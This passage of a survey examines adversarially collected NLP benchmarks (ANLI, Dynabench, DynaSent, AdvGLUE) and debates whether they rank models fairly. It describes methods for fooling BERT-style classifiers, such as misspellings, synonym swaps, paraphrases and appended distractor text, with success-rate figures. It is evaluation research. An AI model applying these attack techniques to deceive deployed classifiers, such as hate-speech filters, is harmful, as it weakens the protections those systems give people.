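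In round 1, annotators wrote anything they thought would fool the model. A second annotator checked each entry and sent doubtful ones to experts, who reviewed 1,011 and discarded 385.

In round 2, the team gave annotators a list of "pivots", methods that earlier research had found to confuse hate detectors. Annotators also made perturbations, the smallest edits that reverse an entry's label. For example, replacing "black people" with "the local council" can turn a hateful statement into an ordinary complaint. Perturbations made up half of the data from round 2 onwards. In round 2, annotators made them without seeing the model's answers, so those entries are only loosely adversarial.

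Round 2 also exposed problems with rewarding people for fooling a model. Some annotators found a sentence pattern that worked and repeated it with the name of one group after another, partly to cover many groups and partly to increase their own success rates. The team banned such templates, which are easy for the next model to learn. Other entries were unrealistic.

The researchers then found that their model did well on test data from annotators whose work it had trained on, but much worse on data from other annotators. They therefore drew about half of each test set from annotators whose work was in neither the training nor the development data. ANLI had used exclusive writers for the same purpose.

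For round 3, annotators found real hateful posts and changed them substantially before submitting them. This made the data more realistic but also harder to label. Subtle or implied abuse rose from 15% to 24% of the hateful entries. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when perfect, fell from 0.815 to 0.55. Some of the added difficulty may therefore have come from entries that people disagreed on. Round 4 also drew on real material.

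Annotators fooled the later models less often, and those models were more accurate on the data from every round. Accuracy also rose on HateCheck, an outside test made up of short cases that each target a particular difficulty in detecting hate. The first model scored 60%, and the score reached 95% by round 4, or 94% according to Kiela and colleagues.

The gain on HateCheck is much better evidence of robustness than a higher score on the project's own test sets, because nobody wrote HateCheck to fool these particular models. It does not show how much the adversary model contributed. The later models had also learned from more than 20,000 new entries by trained annotators, including many perturbations, and ordinary data of the same quality might have produced much of the gain. The pivots also gave annotators practice with the kind of well-known difficulties that HateCheck covers.

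### Editing real reviews

In *DynaSent*, the sentiment project, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid repetitive and unrealistic writing. They were concerned that people who have to invent sentences fall back on a few strategies, which then become cues to the label. Their first round therefore used existing sentences. They trained a RoBERTa model on standard sentiment datasets and used it to search about 8 million reviews from Yelp, a site for rating local businesses. Half of the sentences they sampled were ones that the model classified as positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews.

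A good review can contain a complaint, so a review's star rating did not determine the label of each sentence. Five workers labelled each sentence, and it received a label only if at least three agreed. The model classified "I was very mistaken, it was much more!" as negative, but four of the five workers labelled it positive. The researchers built the round's test set so that this model scored at chance, 33.3 on each of the three labels. This makes the first round closer to adversarial filtering than to having people write sentences to fool a model.

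The team then trained a second model with the new data and put it on Dynabench. Some workers wrote a sentence from scratch to fool it, while others were given a real review sentence to edit. Kiela and colleagues report that the second group usually made substantial changes and produced more linguistically diverse sentences. According to Potts and colleagues, the edited sentences were also closer to natural ones in length and vocabulary. These are good reasons to prefer editing, although more natural sentences do not alone prove that a test measures robustness better.

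The first model was not used in round 2, so its score there is a small test of transfer. It averaged 56.8 on the round 2 test, compared with 72.2 to 79.7 on three ordinary review datasets. Sentences written to fool the second model were therefore difficult for the first one too, but it still scored far above chance.

The finished dataset contained 121,634 sentences. Potts and colleagues promised to create a second version with future models once those models had solved the first.

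### Objections and replies

The most practical objection was the price. Kiela and colleagues report a cost of $1.00 per ANLI example, well above that of older NLI datasets, and test examples may have cost more. Only confirmed model errors could enter the test set, and these made up less than a tenth of the hypotheses people wrote. If $1.00 is the price per hypothesis written, each usable test example cost more than $10.

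Kiela and colleagues accepted the higher cost in the hope that each example would be more useful to researchers. They also hoped that volunteers would take part for fun, and planned badges and a public ranking of the people who were best at fooling the models.

*Rethinking Benchmarking in AI* (Kiela, 2022) describes question answering experiments with a later, faster method, in which a generative model helped people write adversarial questions. Ordinary collection took a median of 56.3 seconds per example, and 0.63% of the examples were confirmed errors. When the assistant suggested both questions and answers, the median fell to 43.8 seconds and the share of confirmed errors rose to 6.08%. But the assistant was trained on earlier adversarial examples, so its suggestions may have led writers back to known weaknesses.

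Another objection was that scores lose their meaning if the test keeps changing. Kiela and colleagues reply that machine translation researchers already work with changing tests. The translation contest WMT regularly issues new test sets, and researchers don't treat scores on the 2014 and 2016 sets as comparable. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing models on all rounds and on good fixed tests, perhaps giving more weight to recent rounds. Including earlier rounds would also show whether a new model had lost abilities they tested.

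Tasks in which a model writes free text are harder to fit into Dynabench, because the platform must decide immediately whether the model has made a mistake. This is easy for a label or an extracted phrase but hard for a summary. Kiela and colleagues considered turning such tasks into multiple-choice questions with difficult wrong answers, or asking the human writer whether the model's text was good enough, but left both options for further research. They also conceded that they could not account for future models that had not yet served as adversaries, a limitation central to the dispute over whether adversarially collected tests depend too much on the adversary model.

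### Dynaboard and Dynatask

Facebook AI added Dynaboard in May 2021, partly to deal with changing scores. On most leaderboards, researchers submit a score or a file of answers, so an old model has no result on a new test. With *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), researchers uploaded the model itself, so the platform could run every model on the same hardware and test old models again whenever a new round or metric appeared. Uploaded models could also serve as adversaries.

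Dynaboard reported speed, memory use, fairness and robustness as well as accuracy or F1. It combined these measures into a Dynascore, using estimates of how much performance users would give up for an improvement in another measure. Performance had half of the weight by default, but users could change the weights.

"Robustness" has a narrower meaning on Dynabench than in the debate about adversarial tests. The platform added spelling mistakes to an example or paraphrased it slightly, then measured how often the model's answer stayed the same. It measured fairness similarly, by changing pronouns or replacing names with ones more common in another ethnic group.

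*Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala et al., 2022) includes a question answering leaderboard that shows the weakness of these measures. One entry was a dummy system that always returned the entire passage as its answer. Its F1 was only 5.99, but it had the highest fairness score of the ten systems, 95.97, and the third-highest robustness score, 91.61. The best real system scored 92.62 on robustness. A system can be perfectly consistent and almost always wrong, so Dynaboard's robustness score means little without the performance score. The dummy system's low F1 still put it last in the overall ranking.

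Dynatask, announced in September 2021, made it easier to add tasks to Dynabench (Facebook AI, 2021). Task owners previously needed the Dynabench team's help and, for most projects, months of coding. With Dynatask, they could write a short configuration file specifying the inputs, outputs and metrics, and the system built the pages for writing, checking and scoring examples.

By April 2022 the platform had grown to 24 tasks and 559,229 examples from 5,595 workers, according to Thrush and colleagues. New projects covered hate expressed through emoji, questions about images and trivia questions. Other new projects did not collect adversarial examples. A translation contest with more than 10,000 language pairs used the site only to run and rank models, and an image-labelling contest asked entrants to submit training data.

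### Did the target keep moving?

The same totals include only 38 rounds of data collection, or about 1.6 per task. The first four tasks were already listed with 13 rounds a year earlier, so few of the newer tasks can have gone through repeated rounds. The 20-round NLI experiment on ten passages also ran on the platform, but its purpose was to study training.

The fourth round of ANLI is the clearest test of Dynabench's promise of repeated collection, but there is no good evidence that its owners ever released it as a finished test set. The NLI leaderboard that Ma and colleagues described in 2021 used rounds 1 to 3, and Thrush and colleagues still called ANLI an ongoing project in 2022. Potts's course slides, *Natural Language Inference*, introduce Dynabench but list only three ANLI rounds. The fourth round may still have been released later or with little notice.

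In 2022, Meta (formerly Facebook) transferred the platform to MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its tests of computer hardware. MLCommons said it planned to make the site easier to use and to support more kinds of benchmark, starting with DataPerf, a set of contests about the quality of training and test data. It later merged the Dynabench and DataPerf teams into one working group on data for machine learning. When it announced the merger, MLCommons still described Dynabench as a place where people try to fool current models. It listed new collaborations with partners such as NASA and Common Crawl, but gave no schedule for further rounds of the original tasks.

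Four of the platform's developers were more positive in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 Contextual AI article. They wrote that Dynabench was "still going strong" and that its adversarial datasets remained "far from solved". If so, the launch announcement's rule did not yet require new rounds, but it would once models mastered the old ones.

It is hard to tell what the site hosted in 2025 and 2026. Contests or private projects may still use the code, but there is no clear sign of new public rounds for the four original tasks in those years.

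A change in who paid for the work may help explain this. At launch, Meta AI promised to fund annotators for the first four tasks. By 2022, Thrush and colleagues were telling task owners to find and pay their own annotators. Owners may also have had little reason to continue after one or two rounds, since they could already publish a paper, and another round would cost more per confirmed error and make the existing scores harder to compare.

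## Adversarial GLUE: automated attacks checked by people

Most of the examples that people wrote for ANLI and Dynabench did not fool the model, so the ones that did were expensive. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used programs to generate most of the examples and paid people only to check the results. They built their test, usually called AdvGLUE, by running attack programs on examples from five of GLUE's tasks and adding some human-written items from earlier projects, including ANLI.

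### From GLUE example to test item

Two of the five tasks are MultiNLI, with its three labels, and SST-2, the film-review sentences. The other three are:

- QQP: deciding whether two questions from Quora ask the same thing
- QNLI: deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question
- RTE: a small inference dataset with only two labels, entailment and no entailment

The team built most of the test as follows:

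1. They took source examples from GLUE's public development sets, using all of SST-2 and RTE and a sample of 1,000 from each larger set.
2. Attack programs edited each example until a surrogate model answered it wrongly. A surrogate is the model that an automated attack searches against, in the hope that the resulting example also fools other models. The surrogates were BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, all trained on GLUE.
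3. The team kept an edited example only if it fooled all three surrogates.
4. They discarded examples in which an attack on individual words had changed more than 15% of the words. For rewritten sentences, they kept the ones that an automatic similarity measure rated closest to the original.
5. Five online workers labelled each remaining example. It entered the test if at least four of them agreed and their label matched the original one.

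Workers first had to label 20 ordinary GLUE examples and get at least 85% right. About 100 people tried for each task, and 70 qualified for SST-2 but only 33 for MultiNLI.

The attacks on individual words find and replace the words that most affect the surrogate's answer. TextBugger misspells them, TextFooler swaps in words with similar numerical representations, BERT-ATTACK uses BERT to generate words that fit the context, and SememePSO chooses replacements using a hand-built database of word meanings. CompAttack combines these methods. In one published item, a reviewer writes that "the primitive force of this film seems to bubble up" from the memory of the combatants. Changing "bubble" to "bybble" switched all three surrogates' answers from positive to negative.

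Other attacks work on whole sentences. Some paraphrase a sentence to fit a different grammatical pattern. Others add irrelevant text, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true" at the end of a hypothesis.

The human-written items include template sentences about negation and the order of events, number problems from the NLI stress tests, distracting sentences from Adversarial SQuAD, and 193 items from ANLI. The test set has 4,978 items, of which 51% come from word-level attacks, 34% from sentence-level attacks, and 15% from earlier human-written datasets.

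Wang and colleagues did not submit the human-written items or the ones with irrelevant additions to the five votes because they considered them valid already. These 1,760 items make up 35% of the test, so people checked about two thirds of AdvGLUE. Skipping the check is reasonable for an addition like "and true is true", which cannot alter what a hypothesis entails.

Researchers had to submit their models to get a score on the hidden test set. The team released the test set with its labels in January 2024, according to AdvGLUE's website.

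### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of originally correct examples that the attack turns wrong. For a surrogate f, an attack A, and source examples x with correct labels y, it is

ASR = (number of examples with f(x) = y and f(A(x)) ≠ y) / (number of examples with f(x) = y).

The formula in the paper adds up a separate ratio for each example, which would require dividing by zero whenever the surrogate misclassified the original example. The team evidently meant the ratio of the two totals.

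This rate counts an attack as successful even if it turns the text into nonsense. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculate a curated success rate. It has the same denominator, but an edited example counts in the numerator only if it survived all the filtering. The filter rate is the share of apparent successes that the filtering removed:

filter rate = 1 − curated ASR / ASR.

On SST-2, for example, TextFooler had a success rate of 95.4% and a curated rate of 9.0%, so the filter rate was about 91%. No attack had a curated rate above 11% on any task. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a similar correction, a "real" success rate that counts only edits that readers think preserve the original meaning.

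TextBugger did best overall. It had the highest curated rate on three of the five tasks, probably because readers can understand a misspelled word more easily than a wrong one. As a result, typos are the largest group of word-level items in the test.

### Was 90% of the output really invalid?

Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the original meaning or misled the human annotators. Their own breakdown of the word-level attacks supports a weaker claim. It gives the percentage of successful attacks that each filter removed, averaged over the five programs:

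| Task | Did not fool all surrogates | Changed too many words | Too little agreement among people | People agreed on a different label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| MultiNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

The automatic filters removed about 80% of the examples before anyone read them. Many of the removed examples may have been valid. An edited example can still be a fair test if it fools BERT but not RoBERTa, or if a fifth of its words have been changed.

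People rejected between 53% and 71% of the examples they read, depending on the task. This rate is a better estimate of how often the attacks spoiled a text, although it covers only examples that had passed the earlier filters. The transfer filter probably raised the rate, because an edit that changes the correct answer will appear to fool every competent model. The limit on changed words probably lowered it.

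Some of the rejected examples would have failed the human check even without an attack. On unedited MultiNLI items, a qualified worker matched the official label only 80.4% of the time, and a majority vote did so 85% of the time.

The votes nonetheless show that the attacks made texts much harder to label. Fleiss' kappa was between 0.60 and 0.74 on ordinary GLUE items. On the attacked items, it was between 0.11 and 0.38 before Wang and colleagues discarded those with fewer than four matching votes, and between 0.44 and 0.67 afterwards. They call the final agreement comparable with that of SNLI and ANLI, but it was somewhat lower on most tasks, even after this filtering.

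Adversarial GLUE also reports human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the finished items, measured by comparing one randomly chosen worker's label with the majority label of the same five workers. Since at least four of the five had to agree, the result could hardly have been much below 80%. It is therefore not an independent estimate of how well people would do on the test.

A few bad items seem to have survived. One published QQP example originally paired "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" with "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?", which ask about different ages. The attack rewrote the first question as "You can learn MMA at 24?" The official label is still "not equivalent", so the surrogates' answer of "equivalent" counts as an error, although most readers would probably give the same answer.

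### How invalid attacks understate robustness

If an edit changes the correct answer but the label stays the same, a model that reads the new text correctly is marked wrong. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give an example in which TextFooler changed a director's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT reasonably changed its answer from positive to negative.

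*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) had reported that TextFooler preserved meaning, grammar and the labels people would choose. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning of the passage. TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". Morris and colleagues think earlier studies got better results because they asked whether two texts were similar, and long texts that differ by a few words are similar even if one of those words reverses the meaning.

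"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" (Morris et al., 2020) tightened TextFooler's limits on word substitutions until people agreed, on average, that the edits preserved meaning, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, so most of its earlier success had depended on loose limits.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, came to a harsher conclusion about four attacks. They asked workers to rate single word replacements on a scale from 1 to 7, then estimated the chance that every replacement in an attacked text was acceptable:

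P(valid attack) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words and q is the share of replacements that people accept. For TextFooler q was about 0.24, so an attack that changes three words has a chance of only 0.24³, or 1.4%. By this estimate, between 96% and 99% of successful attacks failed to preserve meaning. The formula assumes that replacements are independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is untrue but think makes the estimate generous to the attacks.

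However, a classification test only needs the label to stay correct, and a review can lose some of its meaning and still be clearly positive. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 participants to judge reviews altered by nine word-level attacks. Participants gave the official sentiment label to 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the attacked ones. A model that read exactly as these people did would therefore lose about 17 points without misreading the reviews.

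The damage depended heavily on the attack. With two of the nine, BAE and CLARE, participants gave the official label only 55.4% of the time, which is close to guessing. With TextFooler they did so 85.9% of the time, which is not significantly different from the rate for original texts. TextFooler therefore often changes the meaning of a review but seldom its overall sentiment. The 96% to 99% figure is fair evidence against the claim that such attacks preserve meaning, but the share of labels they make wrong is much lower.

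How often a text keeps its label after an attack also depends on the task. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, reports that about 81% of abusive or harmless messages kept their label, compared with 48% to 52% of sentiment examples. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which counted a sentiment label as lost if the typical worker rated the text neutral.

Newer automated attacks still often fail to preserve a text's meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that human judges found the original meaning in only 7% of its attacked texts, a changed meaning in 63%, and nonsense in 30%. Nearly all of these texts targeted a model that had been trained against attacks, so the attack may have needed more destructive edits to beat it.

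### The original scores

Wang and colleagues trained each model on the ordinary GLUE training data and tested it on both versions of the five tasks. The table shows the averages. SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT are training methods meant to make a model more robust. SMART and FreeLB train the model to give the same answer when the numerical form of the input changes slightly.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Drop |
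|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 | 55.41 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 | 38.91 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 | 41.81 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 | 43.02 |

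Robust training did little to improve scores. SMART raised RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4, FreeLB made almost no difference, and InfoBERT lowered RoBERTa's score. A later method, described in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023), added about 2 points to DeBERTa's score. Switching from RoBERTa to DeBERTa, a better pretrained model with no special defence, raised the score by more than 10 points.

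Scores also varied with the source of the items. DeBERTa got between 63% and 75% right on the word-level attacks, 47% on items with irrelevant additions and 23% on the ANLI items. None of the models had trained on ANLI, and all scored lower on its items than the 33% expected from guessing. The human-written items therefore lowered the averages, although they don't measure how well a model withstands an automated attack.

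### What the transfer filter does to the scores

Most of AdvGLUE consists of rare attack successes. Averaged over the attacks, only between 2% and 7% of the examples that a surrogate had answered correctly led to an item that fooled all three surrogates and passed the human check. These curated success rates are far lower than AdvGLUE scores suggest, so a score should not be read as the accuracy a model would have if someone attacked its ordinary inputs. The 2% to 7% range does not estimate the real danger either, because a determined attacker could succeed more often by trying several programs on each text and keeping edits that fool only the model under attack.

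The filter also puts BERT and RoBERTa at a disadvantage. The versions in the table are new copies of the surrogates, fine-tuned from different random starting points, and most of the items had already fooled an earlier copy of each. BERT scored below chance on every task, as one would expect from this selection. RoBERTa did better than T5 on GLUE but was 6.6 points behind it on AdvGLUE. The scores alone don't show whether T5 is more robust or benefited from not being a surrogate.

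Some weaknesses were specific to a single copy of a model. Every word-level item had fooled the old RoBERTa and the ensemble, but the new RoBERTa got between 50% and 60% of them right, depending on the attack. This is not a good score, since guessing would give about 50% on most of the tasks, but fine-tuning the same network again corrected many of the errors.

Wang and colleagues address the concern that a model could top their ranking simply by making different mistakes from the surrogates. They argue that the filter selects weaknesses shared by many models. Their main evidence is that ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate and had different pretraining, still scored 8.5 points below RoBERTa.

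That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the whole gap comes from two tasks. ELECTRA did slightly better than RoBERTa on SST-2 and QQP and 5 points better on QNLI. But it scored only about 17% on MultiNLI, where guessing gives 33%, and 23% on RTE, where guessing gives 50%. It is odd that attacks aimed at BERT and RoBERTa misled ELECTRA more than they misled BERT. If a mistake in the evaluation had swapped the two RTE labels, ELECTRA's true score would be 77%, close to ALBERT's 73% and DeBERTa's 79%. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, but the case for shared weaknesses should not depend on these two scores.

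The other models provide better support. T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa were not surrogates either, and each lost between 32 and 34 points, though part of that loss came from the human-written items. Before filtering, between 36% and 59% of the successful word-level attacks fooled all three surrogates. The share was highest on MultiNLI and much lower on SST-2, which fits the finding in *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) that attacked examples transfer better in inference than in text classification. However, the share was lowest on QNLI, which is also an inference task.

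Agreement between BERT and RoBERTa is also a lenient test of transfer. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) reports that attacks transfer better within a family of models than between families, and it places BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT in the same family. A surrogate with a very different design would have made the filter more convincing.

### Compared with human writing

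An attack program can produce thousands of candidates for the price of computing time, and it works on any task with suitable data. The main expense is paying people to check the candidates. For MultiNLI, the published pay rates come to at most $0.20 per vote, or $1.00 for five votes. Workers rejected about 70% of the word-level items they read, so each accepted item cost up to about $3.40. An accepted SST-2 item cost less than $1, and a usable ANLI test item probably cost more than $10.

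However, the programs cover a narrower range of language than human writers do, because they can only edit sentences already in GLUE and must leave the correct answer unchanged. Misspellings and awkward synonyms test whether a model can handle noise, but unlike many ANLI items, they do not require a new inference.

Examples written by people are not always valid, however. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked people to fool a sentiment model by replacing words, as automated attacks do. They needed only 10.9 attempts on average, while some programs needed thousands. But independent readers confirmed the original sentiment in only 58% of the successful human edits, compared with 93% for TextFooler. ANLI's writers had more freedom, because they could write a new sentence to fit the label instead of editing an existing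 sentence without changing its label.

AdvGLUE's attacks are also fixed. Most of the programs date from 2018 to 2020, and the team ran them once, against models of that period. Developers who know the attacks can prepare for them. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on similar word replacements and had it combine its answers to eight randomly altered copies of each text. This cut TextFooler's success rate from 85–90% to about 4% and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than a point. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) also finds that simple measures can defeat such attacks, and argues that current versions of them do not probe a model deeply enough.

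Running the same attack programs against a newer model would at least show whether it has weaknesses that BERT and RoBERTa lacked. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a successor, AdvGLUE++, in which the AdvGLUE team did this for large language models.

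## The argument that such tests reward different mistakes

The builders of ANLI, Dynabench and AdvGLUE kept examples because particular models got them wrong, and this selection changes what a score means. Suppose a test consists only of the errors of an adversary model, A. Any other model, B, then scores the probability that B is right given that A is wrong:

score of B = P(B right | A wrong) = 1 − P(A and B both wrong) / P(A wrong).

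The formula leaves out B's errors on examples that A answered correctly, so B can score higher either by making fewer errors or by making them on different examples.

### How a worse model can come first

Suppose writers produce 1,000 candidate examples, all with correct labels, and the test consists of the 100 that model A labels incorrectly. Models C and D were not used to build the test.

| Model | Errors on all 1,000 | Errors among A's 100 | Errors elsewhere | Overall accuracy | Test score |
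|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 50% |
| D | 200 | 20 | 180 | 80% | 80% |

The order is C, A, D by overall accuracy but D, C, A on the test. C is a version of A that corrects half of A's errors and makes no new ones. D fails on 20% of the items A gets wrong and 20% of the items A gets right, so its errors are unrelated to A's. That is enough to put D first on the test, without any special design.

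Adding more items of the same kind would make the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it, because a gap of 30 points on 100 items is already too large to be luck.

The test contains A's worst cases, so it would compare A and D unfairly even if, as a defender could argue, such tests are meant to measure the worst case rather than overall accuracy. Most of D's failures are among the 900 candidates left out, and the same search aimed at D would have found twice as many errors as it found for A.

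### What must hold for the ranking to be trusted

A model that beats another on the test is more accurate overall only if it avoids more errors on the test than it adds elsewhere. D makes 30 fewer errors than C on the test but 180 more elsewhere, so it is less accurate overall. The test ranking would be a safe guide to overall accuracy if all the models made about the same number of errors on the examples that A answered correctly.

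ANLI's third round shows how hard this condition is to meet. Confirmed errors made up 8.6% of the hypotheses people wrote, so XLNet's lead of 3.9 points over RoBERTa on that round's test corresponds to about a third of one percent of all the hypotheses. The adversary gave the intended label to about 83% of the hypotheses. XLNet would lose its overall lead if its error rate on these were just 0.4 percentage points higher than RoBERTa's. Nie and colleagues put these hypotheses in the training set, so models trained on ANLI can't be fairly compared on them.

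Even that comparison would cover only the hypotheses people chose to write while watching the adversary's answers. Writers who see the adversary handle one kind of sentence correctly will move on to another, so the adversary also affects which hypotheses get written.

The condition is easier to meet if better models also get right most of what weaker models get right. Mania and Sra (2020) measured this for 66 models on ImageNet, a large photograph classification test, in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* For each pair of models, they calculated the probability that the less accurate one was right while the more accurate one was wrong. This probability was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of them.

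In the worked example, D is right on 80 of A's errors, so the figure for D and A is 8%, which is high but within the ImageNet range. Even 5% is a lot when A misses only 10% of the candidates, because those extra errors could cancel a lead of up to 50 points on the test. But the ImageNet models were much less accurate than A, so their figures may not apply to strong language models.

Counting how often two models agree is a poor check of whether their errors overlap. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors will agree on at least 81% of examples, because both are usually right. A and D are both right or both wrong on 74% of the candidates, which is exactly what chance would produce.

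### Bowman and Dahl's case

Bowman and Dahl made the general argument in 2021, writing that gathering the failures of today's models is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for building a good test. Researchers could instead improve ordinary tests with better writing methods, more careful labels and more examples, and a test full of failures may still cover the task badly.

Their first specific concern is that the test omits skills the adversary has mastered. Suppose 180 of the 900 candidates that A answers correctly depend on negation, and D fails all 180. The test contains none of them, so D still comes first although it has lost an ability the task requires. The loss was less complete in ANLI because writers kept finding difficult uses of negation and numbers, but simple uses are the most likely to disappear.

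Bowman and Dahl also worry about incentives, because a developer can top the ranking with a model that is different but not better. For example, a developer could deliberately pretrain a model on text that excludes everything the adversary was pretrained on, so that the two share fewer errors. Bowman and Dahl warn that this could slow progress and lead to false claims of discovery. They do not give an example of a developer doing it, but D shows that a misleading win does not require intent.

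They propose four criteria for a good benchmark:

- A good score should imply robust performance on the task, within the kind of text the benchmark covers.
- The labels should be accurate and unambiguous.
- The test should be large or hard enough to detect real differences between models.
- The benchmark should reveal harmful social biases and should not favor biased models.

Adversarial collection helps most with the third criterion, since harder examples leave more room for improvement. But the worked example shows that a test can detect a difference very reliably and still rank the models in the wrong order. The alternative, a much larger ordinary test, is expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions about the speed of the work.

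They do see a place for adversarial *competitions*, in which organisers compare how hard it is to find valid examples that fool each system. This removes the selection problem because every system is tested on its own errors. With the same 1,000 candidates, the error rates would be 5% for C, 10% for A and 20% for D, which ranks the systems correctly. A fair competition would need equally skilled writers and equally hard passages for each system.

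In his slides *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman makes the same distinction more sharply. He considers adversarial collection promising for producing training data, analysing models and comparing the robustness of a known set of models, but "unfixably broken" as a way to create benchmark test sets.

### The Dynabench team's replies

As remedies, Kiela and colleagues suggest using models with several architectures as adversaries, reporting scores on all rounds, and using ordinary tests alongside the adversarial ones. The table shows these remedies applied to the same 1,000 candidates. Some scores are ranges because the example does not specify how many errors C and D have in common.

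| Test | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 candidates | 90 | 95 | 80 |
| A's errors only | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Every error made by A or D (280 items) | 64 | 82 | 29 |
| Only errors made by both A and D (20 items) | 0 | 0–100 | 0 |
| Average of a round on A's errors and a round on D's | 45 | 70–75 | 40 |
| Average of a round on A's errors and a round on C's | 0 | 25 | 70–90 |
| Average of A's errors and an ordinary test | 45 | 72.5 | 80 |

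Using several adversaries is a perfect remedy if D is one of them and the test includes every error that either A or D makes. Those 280 items also include all of C's errors, so the test contains every error of every model in the comparison and must rank them correctly. If an item has to fool both adversaries, as AdvGLUE's items had to fool all three surrogates, only 20 items remain and A and D both score zero. The rule for combining adversaries therefore matters as much as their number. Kiela and colleagues used two architectures for the fourth round of ANLI, but do not specify whether an example had to fool one or both. Rounds 2 and 3 used several copies of RoBERTa, so they still targeted a single architecture.

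Later work on filtering suggests how many adversaries might be enough. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) studied benchmarks whose builders remove questions that too many models on a panel answer correctly. One model's vote matters only when the other votes leave a question exactly at the threshold. The builders then keep the question if that model fails it and remove it if the model solves it. A model's own vote therefore can never raise its score on the remaining questions, provided the researchers score the same answers they counted as votes.

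Li measured this penalty by replaying the filters with randomly chosen panels. With four models, the penalty for a model on the panel was roughly 8 to 10 points. With eight, it was 4.1 points on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and 6.5 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. It fell to 0.4 points with 96 models on BigCodeBench and to 1.0 with 64 on MMLU. So an ensemble of two architectures is probably much too small to remove the disadvantage, although filtering existing questions is not the same as having people write new ones.

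When four of eight panel members came from one family of models, other models in that family that had not voted also scored 0.66 points lower on BigCodeBench than they did with a more varied panel. The effect is small, but larger panels did not reliably reduce the part of the penalty that came from having relatives on the panel. A large panel drawn mostly from one family could still put that family at a disadvantage.

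More rounds help only if they target the right models. Kiela and colleagues start each round from the current state of the art. In this example, a team that chose its second adversary by adversarial score would pick D, which would then fall to last place, making the order correct. If the team relied on ordinary accuracy instead, it would pick C, the best model, and D would keep its lead because nobody would have searched for D's errors yet.

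An ordinary test alone ranks the models correctly, but averaging its scores with those from the adversarial test can make the ranking wrong again. With equal weights, D still ranks first. C overtakes D only if the adversarial test has less than a third of the weight, and all three models are in the right order only if it has less than a ninth. Reporting the two scores separately would be better, because D's 80% on both tests would then look odd next to C's 95% and 50%.

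### Models that do not exist yet

Kiela and colleagues address the question of how to account for future models that have not served as adversaries, and answer, "Obviously, we can't—so this is a very valid criticism." They argue that a varied group of adversaries is still a reasonable approximation if its members are already good at the task. Good models' errors should lie close to the boundary between the labels, where later models will also struggle. They add that this is not guaranteed.

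Suppose the worked example included a new model, E, that makes 150 errors, none of them among the 280 items that A or D got wrong. E would get the only perfect score on the combined test, although its overall accuracy of 85% is lower than A's. Using a better adversary does not solve this problem, since E would also score 100% on a test made up of C's 50 errors.

E is an extreme case, since real models tend to find the same examples hard. If later models still got right nearly everything their predecessors did, and differed mainly in how many old errors they fixed, the ranking would be trustworthy. The formula proves that an adversarial ranking can be wrong, but only experiments can show how often this happens. Bowman's "unfixably broken" therefore seems too strong if it means that such rankings are usually wrong. It seems fair if it means that no choice of current adversaries can guarantee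 a correct ranking of future models.

### Does repeated collection keep making models better?

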